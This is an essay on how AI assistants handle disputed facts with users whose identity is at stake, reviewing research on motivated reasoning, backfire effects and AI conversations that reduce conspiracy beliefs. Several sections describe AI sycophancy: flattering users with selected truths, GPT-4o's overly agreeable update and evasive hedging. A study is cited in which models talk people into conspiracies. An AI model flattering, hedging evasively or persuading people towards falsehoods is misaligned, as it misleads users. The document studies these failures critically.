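# How AI assistants should present disputed facts to people whose identity is at stake

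## What makes a factual dispute personal, and how can an assistant's answer go wrong?

Many people now use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to look things up. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they searched for information with them. Most factual questions don't affect anyone's sense of identity, but some do because people argue about the answer in public and have come to treat it as a sign of belonging to a group.

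In an invented exchange, a man tells an assistant that he has worked underground for twenty-two years, as his father did, and that his daughter has come home from school saying coal is heating the planet. He asks it to confirm that the warming is mostly natural. The assistant replies that he is right to question what schools teach, that the climate has always changed, and that scientists still debate the details of how much people contribute. Each part of the reply has some truth in it, but the whole leaves him with the false belief that the warming is mostly natural. Human activity is the main driver of the present warming, and climate scientists do not seriously dispute that.

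The miner asked about a *disputed empirical claim*, meaning a claim about the world that is open in principle to evidence and on which people publicly disagree. He is also an *invested user*, a person for whom accepting or rejecting a claim bears on a group, cause, occupation or way of life they identify with. His stake is his trade. A party loyalist has a similar stake in whether crime fell under her party's president, an animal-rights campaigner has one in whether fish feel pain, and someone who heats the house with wood may have one in what the smoke does to the neighbours' lungs. Even a weak attachment can create such a stake. In a 2024 study by Alberto Prati and Charlotte Saucet, British participants who were assigned the Moderna or the Pfizer vaccine came to see theirs as the safest and most effective, and misremembered having preferred it all along.

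The stake depends on the person as well as the topic. A climatologist could ask the miner's exact question and have no personal stake in the answer, so an assistant has to guess at the stake from the message. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests three ways a user's politics can enter a question: contested terms, politically loaded premises, and what users disclose about themselves. The miner disclosed his job. He could instead have used a contested term, such as "climate alarmism", or a loaded premise, by asking why teachers hide the fact that warming is natural. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes users who state an identity from users who state an opinion. The miner did both, and an assistant could respond to either.

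A person may respond to an unwelcome answer with *motivated reasoning*, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion they want, and not only a correct one. The psychologist Ziva Kunda, who described it in 1990, noted that people cannot believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that seems reasonable. An assistant can write such a justification in seconds for any side of a question.

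### Four kinds of dispute

People use the word "controversial" for disagreements that call for quite different answers.

Sometimes the public is divided over a question that scientists have settled. The standard example is the cause of global warming, over which Americans split largely along political lines. In such cases, the assistant should present the scientific answer as settled. Giving the two camps equal weight would be *false balance*, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one.

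In other cases, experts disagree, as they do about whether American liberals or conservatives are more biased when they reason about politics. Peter Ditto and his students pooled the available studies in 2018 and found the two sides equally biased. Jonathan Baron and John Jost disputed the analysis, and Ditto's group replied. Stuart Vyse reviewed the debate and concluded that nobody knows. An assistant that said one side was more biased would be claiming a certainty that doesn't exist, even if a partisan user might like the answer.

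Some disputes persist because the two sides count different things. China emits more carbon dioxide each year than the United States, but the United States emits more per person and has emitted more over its history, so people can use a correct number to blame either country. AI's own energy use is disputed in the same way, because the energy used for one short reply gives a very different impression from the energy used by the whole industry's data centres. A figure is of little use to the reader unless the assistant explains what it covers.

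People can also express a conflict of values as a factual claim. "Nuclear power is too dangerous" sounds like a claim about accidents, and evidence can show how many people have died per unit of electricity. But it can't settle how much risk is acceptable, or how to weigh a rare disaster against steady harm from smoke. In the discussion around *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one contributor proposed that models should explicitly separate empirical claims from value judgements, and say what follows if a person holds a given value. That seems right for the nuclear example, because the user gets the accident figures without being told that they settle whether the risk is acceptable.

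Real questions often mix these together. The miner asked only about the cause of warming, but his question is connected to how much damage each further tonne of carbon does, on which experts give wide ranges, and to whether towns like his should bear the cost of closing the mines, which is largely a matter of fairness.

Whether a question is settled also matters to developers, because they write rules that depend on it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave, asks for factual accuracy on politically sensitive topics. It also asks Claude to try to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". A person or a model has to decide which topics lack consensus before applying that rule. People who reject a settled result usually also deny that it is settled, so the decision will look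 partisan to some of them.

### Three ways to fail the miner

The assistant in the example agreed with him. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. A model can do this without saying anything false, by selecting true statements that flatter the user. *Institutional AI* (2026) explains that sycophancy is hard to catch because agreeable answers look cooperative and kind, so they pass the usual tests of helpfulness. It also warns that a model which has inferred a user's stance may overstate its confidence in that stance. Written rules do not reliably prevent sycophancy. An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively sycophantic even though, as *SpecEval* (2025) points out, OpenAI's published specification prohibited this.

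Now suppose the assistant had told him that this was a myth spread by the fossil-fuel industry, that the science was clear, and that communities like his would have to move on. The central fact is correct this time. But the miner asked about a cause, and the assistant judged his employer and his town in the words of people he may already distrust. Psychologists use the term *source credibility* for how expert and how trustworthy an audience takes a speaker to be. A speaker can seem expert without seeming trustworthy. The miner may accept that the assistant knows the climate research and still see it as an opponent, in which case its expertise will not reassure him.

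Anthropic and OpenAI both try to guard against this. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) starts from the premise that people want their views respected and do not want an AI to patronise them or press an opinion on them. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* asks the company's models to avoid steering users with an agenda. Both documents state intentions, and experiments are needed to measure how much less users learn from an assistant when they feel it has taken sides.

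The assistant could also have avoided the argument by telling the miner that climate is a complex subject, that people hold many views on it, and that he might consult several sources. Nobody could quote that reply against the company that made the assistant, but the miner would learn nothing from it. Anthropic calls this "epistemic cowardice", which it defines as giving "deliberately vague or non-committal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people", and considers it a breach of honesty.

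*Calibration* is the match between the confidence an answer expresses and how often such answers are right, so a calibrated assistant will sometimes have to sound unsure. "Researchers disagree about this" is the correct answer to someone who asks which party's supporters are more biased, but it misleads the miner when he asks about the cause of warming.

Assistants keep hedging partly because it can pass for fairness. Anthropic checks its models with a paired-prompt test, which makes the same request from two opposing sides and compares the answers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, OpenAI's GPT-5, used as a second grader, sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer merely acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people have different perspectives. Claude gave those pairs lower scores. A developer who relied on the more lenient grader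 would unknowingly reward empty answers.

### How preference training works

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example requests paired with suitable replies. In preference training, people compare two replies to the same request and mark the one they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict those choices, and the developer adjusts the chat model towards replies the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization skips the second model and trains the chat model on the marked pairs.

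The weakness is that raters mark the replies they like, which are not always the accurate ones. If they tend to prefer polished replies that agree with them, training will reward agreement. Researchers have widely blamed this stage of training for sycophancy, but two studies from late 2026 complicate that explanation.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three small models whose developers had released the intermediate versions. On every measure, the models' scores after supervised fine-tuning were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Human raters' preferences may still have contributed, because a sizable share of the fine-tuning examples came from larger models that had themselves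 gone through preference training. The result also may not hold for larger models.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that sycophancy covers two behaviours. One is deferring to a claim that the user included in the question, as the miner did. They found this in every model they tested immediately after pre-training. The other is dropping an answer when the user objects, which they found was largely absent at that stage but present in every version after further training.

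The two papers seem to contradict each other on that second behaviour. Both tested the pre-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Yang and colleagues gave it a score of 59% for abandoning correct answers under pressure, while Yao and colleagues found that it abandoned no more than about a fifth, even of the answers it held least firmly. But the first group used four escalating rebuttals, the last of which included a citation, while the second used an objection with no reason given. They also asked different sorts of question. Part of the disagreement over where sycophancy comes from is therefore due to researchers measuring different things. Both groups agree that the tendency to give way is already present by the end of supervised fine-tuning, so better ratings alone are unlikely to remove it.

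### Why fixing one failure can produce another

A developer can penalise agreement to discourage replies like the flattering one to the miner. A model can most easily avoid that penalty by contradicting users more often, and some of those contradictions will sound like they come from the other side of the dispute.

The developer can then train the model to sound impartial. Anthropic has published some of the character traits it has rewarded in training since early 2024, and one is to answer so that nobody could identify the speaker as conservative or liberal. That aim is sensible for a question about tax policy but awkward for the miner's question, because a plain statement that people are causing the warming will sound liberal to many Americans, and the surest way to sound like neither side is to state less. Anthropic also asks for factual accuracy and describes the list of traits as experimental,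 so this doesn't prove that Claude hedges about climate. But accuracy and impartiality, though both reasonable aims, can conflict when a true statement sounds partisan.

Penalising vagueness can push a model towards agreeing with the user, because the model has to commit to an answer and the user's stated view is the nearest cue. Vague answers can also be flattering. One of the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used counts avoiding direct guidance as a form of sycophancy, on the grounds that it protects the user's self-image.

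Making a model firmer may not solve the problem. Yao and colleagues measured how far a model's own answer led the user's suggested answer, as a difference in log-probability, and how much the suggestion reduced that lead. The model switches to the user's answer only if the reduction is at least as large as the lead. Training after pre-training multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty, while accuracy on three of the four question sets changed by only a few points. A model like that changes its answer less often without weighing the user's claim any better, and it holds to its wrong answers as firmly as its right ones. Invested users are sometimes the best-informed people in the conversation. If the miner objects to what the assistant says about how his own pit handles methane, he is probably right, but an assistant trained simply to hold its ground would resist his correction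 just as it would resist his objections about the cause of warming.

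## Do people reject evidence that threatens their identity?

How an assistant should answer the miner depends partly on how he will react. If people reject any evidence that threatens their standing with family and workmates, an accurate reply would do him no good and might even harden his view. In the early 2010s, many psychologists and political scientists believed something close to this about how people treat such evidence. Later experiments suggest that people accept unwelcome facts more readily than that, though researchers still disagree about why people sometimes resist them.

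Ziva Kunda's 1990 review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Circumstances can strengthen either goal. For example, people who expect to defend a judgement think about the evidence more deeply and show less bias. But wanting to be right only helps people who know how to find the right answer. Someone who can't compare two proportions won't read a table of figures correctly just by trying harder.

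In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Charles Taber and Milton Lodge tested whether wanting to reach a particular conclusion affects how people judge political arguments. They gave students at Stony Brook University arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action, and asked them to judge each one as fairly as they could. The students rated the arguments for their own side as stronger, and spent longer on the opposing arguments, thinking of objections. When they could choose what to read, they tended to choose sources that shared their view. These tendencies were clearest in the students who knew most about politics.

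Still, people can call evidence weak and learn from it anyway. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes a 1987 experiment in which Kunda showed people research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee judged the research more harshly than men did, or women who drank little. Yet they also substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. A developer who only asked users whether an answer had convinced them might miss that they had learned from it.

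### The skin cream and the handgun ban

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence that identity distorts reasoning. Its theory is based on *identity-protective cognition*, which is motivated reasoning whose goal is to keep one's standing in, or loyalty to, a group. A miner's opinion about the climate has no measurable effect on the climate, so being wrong does him no harm, but saying the wrong thing at work could lose him friends. On this account, he is better off believing what his workmates believe, however clever he is. The theory applies to few questions, because few facts become signs of group membership. For example, Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections.

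Kahan and colleagues tested this theory against a simpler one, that people get disputed facts wrong because they don't understand science and statistics well enough. If the simpler theory is right, people who are good with numbers should agree more. The researchers gave 1,111 American adults a short test of *numeracy*, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and then a table of made-up results. For some participants, the table described a trial of a skin cream. In one version, they saw the four counts below, without the totals or percentages.

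| | Rash got worse | Rash got better | Total | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 25% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 | 16% |

The question was whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't.

The right way to judge the cream is to compare the proportions of patients who got better, which were about 25% with the cream (75 out of 298) and about 16% without it (21 out of 128). The cream users were more likely to get better. Most people instead look at the biggest number, and the cream seems harmful to them because 223 of its users got worse and only 75 got better. They overlook that an even larger share of the untreated patients got worse. Another common mistake is to compare the 223 who got worse with the cream to the 107 who got worse without it. The first number is larger only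 because more than twice as many people used the cream. Kahan and colleagues chose the counts so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

For other participants, the same counts described cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. In one version, crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 of the cities without one and fell in 21. The data favour the ban, because crime fell in 25% of the cities with a ban and 16% of those without, though at a glance the raw counts make the ban look harmful. Each table also had a version with the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer without changing the numbers.

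Across all four versions, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. Numeracy helped a great deal on the skin cream problem. Three quarters of the people at or above the 90th percentile on the numeracy test answered it correctly, and liberals and conservatives did equally well. On the handgun ban problem, only 57% of that top group were right, and highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it favoured their side than when it hurt their side. The gap was 25 points among less numerate partisans, so skill with numbers had apparently made people more divided.

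Kahan and colleagues explain this by how much effort people put into checking the data. If a liberal who is good at maths glances at the table and thinks the ban increased crime, she dislikes the conclusion, so she does the division and discovers that the data favour the ban. If she thinks at first glance that the ban worked, she has no reason to check and gets the answer wrong. A liberal who is bad at maths does about as badly when the ban seems to have worked, because she doesn't check either. But when the ban seems to have failed, she is less likely to work out that the data favour it, so her politics makes less difference to her answers.

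Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) argue in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* that even if the effect is real, it isn't evidence that people distort the meaning of facts to protect their identity. On this explanation, the liberal who does the division does it correctly and believes what the numbers show. Her politics gave her a reason to calculate but didn't change how she did it. That seems right as a point about what counts as motivated reasoning. But the effect would still be a problem for someone trying to inform the public, because a person who checks only the unwelcome results will end up with lopsided beliefs.

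### Are people who are good with numbers more biased?

People probably don't reject evidence that threatens their identity. The key result in the original experiment was always less certain than its fame suggested. It found numerate people more divided than others by 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could have been as low as 4.

Carmela Ballarini and Steven Sloman did not find the motivated numeracy effect in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), but they did find that people reasoned toward conclusions that fit their politics. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's own website, questioned whether their experiment was a convincing replication. Kahan and Ellen Peters also objected that the failed replications used small samples that did not represent ordinary Americans.

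Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) addressed that objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that samples American households at random, after confirming with one of the original researchers that it was representative enough. They used the original counts and divided the participants among five topics, which were gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Numerate people did better, but their advantage was the same whether or not the answer suited their politics (the estimated interaction was almost exactly zero).

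The pattern was even reversed on gun control, the original topic. Participants with below-average numeracy were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, compared with only 2 points for those with above-average numeracy. This could easily be chance, since only about a fifth of the sample saw the table on gun control.

Most other attempts to replicate the numeracy effect have failed. Stagnaro and colleagues counted six independent teams that had failed, three with mixed results, and one, in Australia, that had succeeded. They classed Emil Persson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) as mixed, but three of the same researchers, writing a year later in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, describe it as having failed to find the effect.

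Studies have repeatedly found the simpler result that people read a table more accurately when they like what it shows. Some recent experiments suggest that this bias depends heavily on how hard the table is to interpret. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave British participants figures on whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased support for Islamic extremism. Participants first worked from raw counts, and their errors tended to favour their ideology. They then saw the same table again with some help. Instructions on how to calculate the proportions reduced the bias only slightly. In another experiment, the researchers added the percentages to the table, and the bias shrank substantially. Because a second look with instructions helped so little, the second look can't be the main reason the percentages worked.

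Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, found a similar benefit from drawing each proportion as a shaded stretch of a line. Among 1,000 American adults, accuracy was 75% higher in relative terms with the lines than with the table, and the lines helped whether or not the data suited the reader's politics. Yu and Opfer found motivated numeracy when they sorted people by their existing beliefs about guns and crime, but not when they sorted them by party and ideology.

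Making numbers easier to compare doesn't always reduce the bias. In 2020, Baker and colleagues made the differences in the table larger without converting them to proportions, and the bias barely changed. It seems to depend on whether readers still have to do a calculation. People who can't or won't do it fall back on what they already think. An assistant can do the division, so it should give an invested user the two percentages and the counts behind them.

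### Motive or prior belief?

A person who reads a table less accurately when it contradicts her party may not be protecting her identity. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticises the two standard designs in this field. In outcome switching, which Kahan and colleagues used, everyone sees the same methods and only the conclusion changes. In party-cue experiments, everyone sees the same information and only the party endorsing it changes. Researchers intend these changes to vary only the participant's motive.

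But someone who supports gun control has usually also heard for years that it reduces crime. A study that finds the opposite conflicts with both her loyalties and her existing beliefs, and researchers can't tell from the experiment which of them made her doubt it. A party label creates the same problem because it is also evidence of how far to trust the claim. People are suspicious of surprising results even when no group is involved. Anyone who read that a daily cigarette strengthens the lungs would rightly look for a flaw in the study.

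Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. It uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose two people each think a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and an assistant tells them it is true. Each person's starting odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.

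- The first person trusts the assistant. She thinks it would call the claim true 80% of the time if it were true and 8% of the time if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 10. Her new odds are 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, which is a probability of 2.5 / 3.5, or about 71%.
- The second person suspects the assistant of repeating a party line. He thinks it would call the claim true 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, a ratio of 1.5. His new odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, which is a probability of 0.375 / 1.375, or about 27%.

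The two people started with the same belief and heard the same sentence, but ended 44 percentage points apart, though neither wanted a particular answer. The formula also allows someone to become less confident in a claim after hearing it. If a third person thinks the assistant is twice as likely to assert this claim when it is false as when it is true, the ratio is 0.5 and their belief falls from 20% to about 11%. An observer would see this person as a clear example of stubbornness.

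The distrust may still be mistaken, because Bayes' rule takes a person's trust as given, and someone can be badly wrong about which sources are reliable. Kahan also replies, as Glüer-Pagin and Spectre explain, that a wish to stay in good standing with a group could be the hidden cause of both the low starting belief and the low likelihood ratio. The calculation would then look impartial even though motive had determined its inputs. Peter Ditto and colleagues have called this an "empirical catch-22", because a prior belief may itself be the product of earlier motivated reasoning.

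Experimenters can avoid part of the problem by fixing the likelihood ratio. In the first study of *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and colleagues showed 501 Americans sixteen political statements. Half would flatter one party if true, and half the other. After judging how likely each statement was, participants saw the word "true" or "false". They knew this signal was right two times in three, so the likelihood ratio was 2. A person who gave a statement a 20% chance and then saw "true" should move to 33%. Someone who moves further than they should for good news about their party, or less far for bad news, is biased even after allowing for their earlier beliefs.

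The researchers tested whether analytical thinkers were the most biased and found little sign that they were. People who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking came closer to the Bayesian answer. But to get this precision, the study used a single word from a source of known accuracy, which is very unlike a real argument. A single word gives people no reasoning to criticize, whereas Taber and Lodge's best-informed students looked for flaws in the arguments they were given.

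Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations another way, by asking people beforehand what they believed about the topic and controlling for their answers. The advantage of a politically welcome answer fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. This is the best evidence in these studies that something besides prior belief contributes, but a survey question captures only some of what a person has absorbed about gun control over a lifetime, and the rest could explain part of the remaining gap.

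Both camps accept that people handle political evidence unevenly. They disagree about how much of this comes from a wish to reach a particular conclusion and how much from honest differences in belief and trust, and most existing experiments can't settle the question. The answer would affect how an assistant should respond. If the miner doubts the source, reasons he can check for himself should help, but better evidence may not help if he is worried about what his workmates would think.

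### The backfire effect

The most alarming claim in this literature is that correcting a false belief can strengthen it, which is called the *backfire effect*. The effect is known largely because of Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). They gave students mock news articles containing a politician's misleading claim, and a randomly chosen half of the students also read a correction. One article quoted President George W. Bush implying that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. The correction cited the official report that found no stockpiles. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to say that Iraq had had such weapons than conservatives who did not read it.

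The first experiment had 130 participants and the second 197, all undergraduates at one American university, and only some of them were conservative. The second experiment did not reproduce the weapons result for conservatives in general, but it did find that a correction about tax cuts backfired among them. About a third of conservatives who read only the claim agreed that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue, compared with about two thirds of those who also read the correction. A correction about stem-cell research did not backfire among liberals, but it didn't make their beliefs more accurate either.

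Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested for backfire on a much larger scale. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) reports five experiments with more than 10,100 participants and 52 political claims, many chosen because they divided the parties. Participants read a politician's misleading statement, and some also read a correction from a neutral source such as government statistics. All participants then said whether they believed the claim. None of the 52 corrections backfired. Wood and Porter had reported one exception in an early draft, the original question about Iraqi weapons, but the effect vanished when they asked it in simpler words.

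Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock tested the related idea that arguments against a person's opinion strengthen that opinion. The idea went back to a 1979 experiment in which 48 students who favoured or opposed the death penalty read mixed evidence about it and said their views had become more extreme. That experiment had no comparison group and relied on the students' own account of how they had changed. For *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Guess and Coppock randomly decided who would see which evidence in three experiments, on gun control (roughly 2,100 people), the minimum wage (1,200) and the death penalty (700). They found no backlash in any of the experiments. Where opinions moved, they moved towards the evidence, even among people who had started on the other side.

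The early studies found a backfire effect that later ones could not, partly because their samples were small and partly because their questions were unreliable. A few unusual answers can swing the average of a small group of conservatives. A person who rates their belief in a claim 4 out of 10 may also rate it 5 the next time without having changed their mind. If a correction came in between, the change looks like backfire. Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues showed in 2022 that the survey items that seemed to backfire were disproportionately those that people answered inconsistently even without a correction.

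Both problems affect a recent attempt to revive the effect, Müller and Holzinger's *When Truth Misleads* (2026). They report that ordinary fact-checking backfired in 39.3% of cases, against 13.6% for a method that adapts to how people judge sources. But they had only 45 participants, spread over three conditions and three kinds of audience, or about five people in each combination. That is far too few to set against Wood and Porter's 10,100. They also attribute backfire to distrust of institutions, yet fact-checking did worst among the participants who trusted institutions most.

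Corrections may still backfire for some people on some subjects, and no experiment can rule that out for every case. But a developer should not design an assistant to withhold corrections for that reason. Telling the miner what causes the warming is likely to make his beliefs more accurate and unlikely to make him more resistant.

### Changed facts and unchanged votes

People can accept a correction of a politician's claim without changing their opinion of the politician. During the 2016 American election campaign, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood tested a correction of Donald Trump's claim that violent crime was rising steeply (*Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, 2020). Readers who saw the official crime figures, including Trump's supporters, held more accurate beliefs afterwards, but their opinion of Trump did not change.

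During the 2017 French presidential campaign, Oscar Barrera and colleagues showed 2,480 voters misleading statements about immigration by the candidate Marine Le Pen, the official figures, both, or neither. The official figures corrected voters' beliefs about immigration. But the misleading statements made voters more likely to support Le Pen, and adding the official figures did not undo this. This may be because even a correction keeps attention on the subject the candidate wants to talk about.

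People can reasonably change a belief without changing their vote. Few people support a candidate because of a single statistic, so correcting one should rarely change whom they support. The miner could learn what he asked about, accept that coal is heating the planet, and still vote against closing his mine because he thinks his town has already sacrificed enough. New facts do sometimes change opinions, as they did slightly in some of Guess and Coppock's experiments, but a correction can succeed without changing a person's politics.

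Corrections also wear off. In an earlier study, published in 2017, Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that Trump's supporters believed his false claims less after reading a correction, but that their belief had partly returned a week later. John Carey and colleagues surveyed people repeatedly in the United States, Britain and Canada during the COVID-19 pandemic. Fact-checks reduced false beliefs about the virus at first, but the improvement had largely disappeared by the next round of the survey, and further fact-checks did not make it accumulate. Porter and Wood found longer-lasting effects in 2021 when they tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

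Nyhan later argued, in a 2021 article, that backfire can't explain why false political beliefs last so long. He argued instead that people forget corrections, and that politicians and media they trust keep repeating the claims. After hearing the assistant's answer once, the miner would hear his workmates' view of it every day. The corrections in these experiments were also short, fixed texts, so readers could not get a reply to their objections.

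## What makes a conversation with an AI change a firmly held belief?

A chatbot can answer objections as they come up. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested whether this helps with conspiracy theories, which many psychologists regarded as almost immune to evidence. They suspected that earlier corrections were too general to work, since two people can believe the same theory for different reasons. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues later collected the arguments that 112 Americans gave for the theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians. About 60% of the claims were each made by only one person. A leaflet couldn't answer them all, but a language model can respond to whichever claim a person makes.

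### The experiment step by step

Take someone who believes that NASA faked the moon landings. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, she would go through these steps:

1. She describes a conspiracy theory that she finds convincing, and then the evidence that led her to it. She might mention that the flag seems to wave in the photographs.
2. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, restates her belief in one sentence.
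3. She rates how confident she is that the sentence is true, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers only analysed people who started at 50 or above.
4. A computer randomly decides what she will talk about. In the treatment group, the model receives her reasons and her rating, with an instruction to persuade her out of the belief. In the comparison group, it talks to her about something unrelated, such as whether she prefers cats or dogs.
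5. She and the model exchange three rounds of messages, which takes about eight minutes.
6. She rates the same sentence again.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory with the model than in the comparison group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Both differences are roughly a fifth of people's initial belief. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory with the model ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the comparison group.

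A few participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, and talking with the model did not lower their belief in it. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that the same kind of conversation can also lead people into conspiracy theories.

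In 2026, the journal that published the paper issued a formal warning about its data. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The finding still looks sound. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data with 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190. Belief still fell by about 20%, and the drop was still present two months later, though the exact point figures may differ slightly from those above. Brendan Nyhan, whose early experiments made the backfire effect famous, told Retraction Watch for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

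### Removing one ingredient at a time

The 2024 experiments couldn't show why the conversations worked. The evidence may have convinced people, but they may also have deferred to a machine that seemed neutral and expert. Perhaps they became less resistant because the model was polite and responded to what they said, or gave in because it wrote so much. The measurement could also have exaggerated the change, because people first rated their belief just after writing out the case for it.

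In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. In their first experiment, they divided 1,290 American believers among eight versions of the conversation.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Inform only | They told the model to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
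| Shorter | They told the model to be as brief as it could while still persuading | 13.8 |
| Announced aim | They told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Debate | They presented the conversation as a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| General statement | They left people's own evidence out of the sentence to be rated | 13.3 |
| Early rating | They asked for the first rating before people explained their evidence | 10.3 |
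| No evidence | They told the model to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the ban on evidence made a clear difference. Even the 3.8 points may overstate the model's effect without evidence, because this experiment had no comparison group that discussed an unrelated topic. In the second experiment, people in such a group lowered their ratings by 1.4 points.

When the model couldn't use evidence, it told stories, drew analogies and appealed to people's feelings. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked them to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. One such claim was that the Apollo flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge to hold it out. That fact rebuts the reason our moon-landing sceptic gave, which no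 appeal to her feelings could do.

The instruction removed facts, sources and logical rebuttals all at once, though, and the model replaced them with emotional appeals that may have put some people off. Costello and colleagues also compared what the model wrote with how far each person's belief moved. Factual rebuttals and references to credible sources were associated with larger falls in belief, while friendliness and storytelling were not. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the model may have written differently to people who were easier to convince.

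The inform-only version matters most for an ordinary assistant, which shouldn't try to change a user's mind every time they disagree. In that version, the model still gave people the facts and arguments against their theory but dropped much of the friendly talk, and belief fell about as far as when the model was trying to persuade. An assistant can therefore give the miner the evidence that people are causing the warming, without flattering him or trying to win him over, and expect much the same effect.

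When the model was told to be brief, conversations averaged 588 words instead of 1,226 and contained about a third fewer factual claims. People seem to need an answer to their particular reason for the belief more than a large number of facts.

Announcing the aim didn't reliably weaken the effect either, so a developer has little to gain by hiding it. But warning people that the model is politically biased does make it less persuasive, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

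### What the experiment could have missed

These comparisons could miss quite large differences. Each had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 6 to 7 points, which is more than half the effect of the full conversation. If announcing the aim had reduced the effect by a quarter, the experiment would probably not have detected it. Costello and colleagues also calculated the probability that each version kept at least half the effect, which was 97% or more for every version except the one without evidence. So none of the other features is essential, but some may help.

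The back-and-forth itself may help change a belief. In the second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, some participants had the full conversation and others received a single message that answered the reasons they had written down. Belief fell by 13.1 points more after the conversation, and 10.3 points more after the single message, than it did among people who discussed an unrelated topic. The single message therefore had about 79% of the conversation's effect. The margin of error ran from 58% to 101%, so the later exchanges may have contributed nothing or as much as two fifths of the effect.

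That helps assistants, because many users read one answer and leave. But the participants had already explained what they believed and why before they received the message. The miner told the assistant only that he thought the warming was mostly natural. If he thinks the sun is responsible, the assistant can tell him that satellites have measured the sun's output since the late 1970s and found no rise that could explain the warming. If he is thinking of past ice ages, that fact won't address his reason. An assistant could briefly cover the two or three most common reasons, or ask him which one he has in mind.

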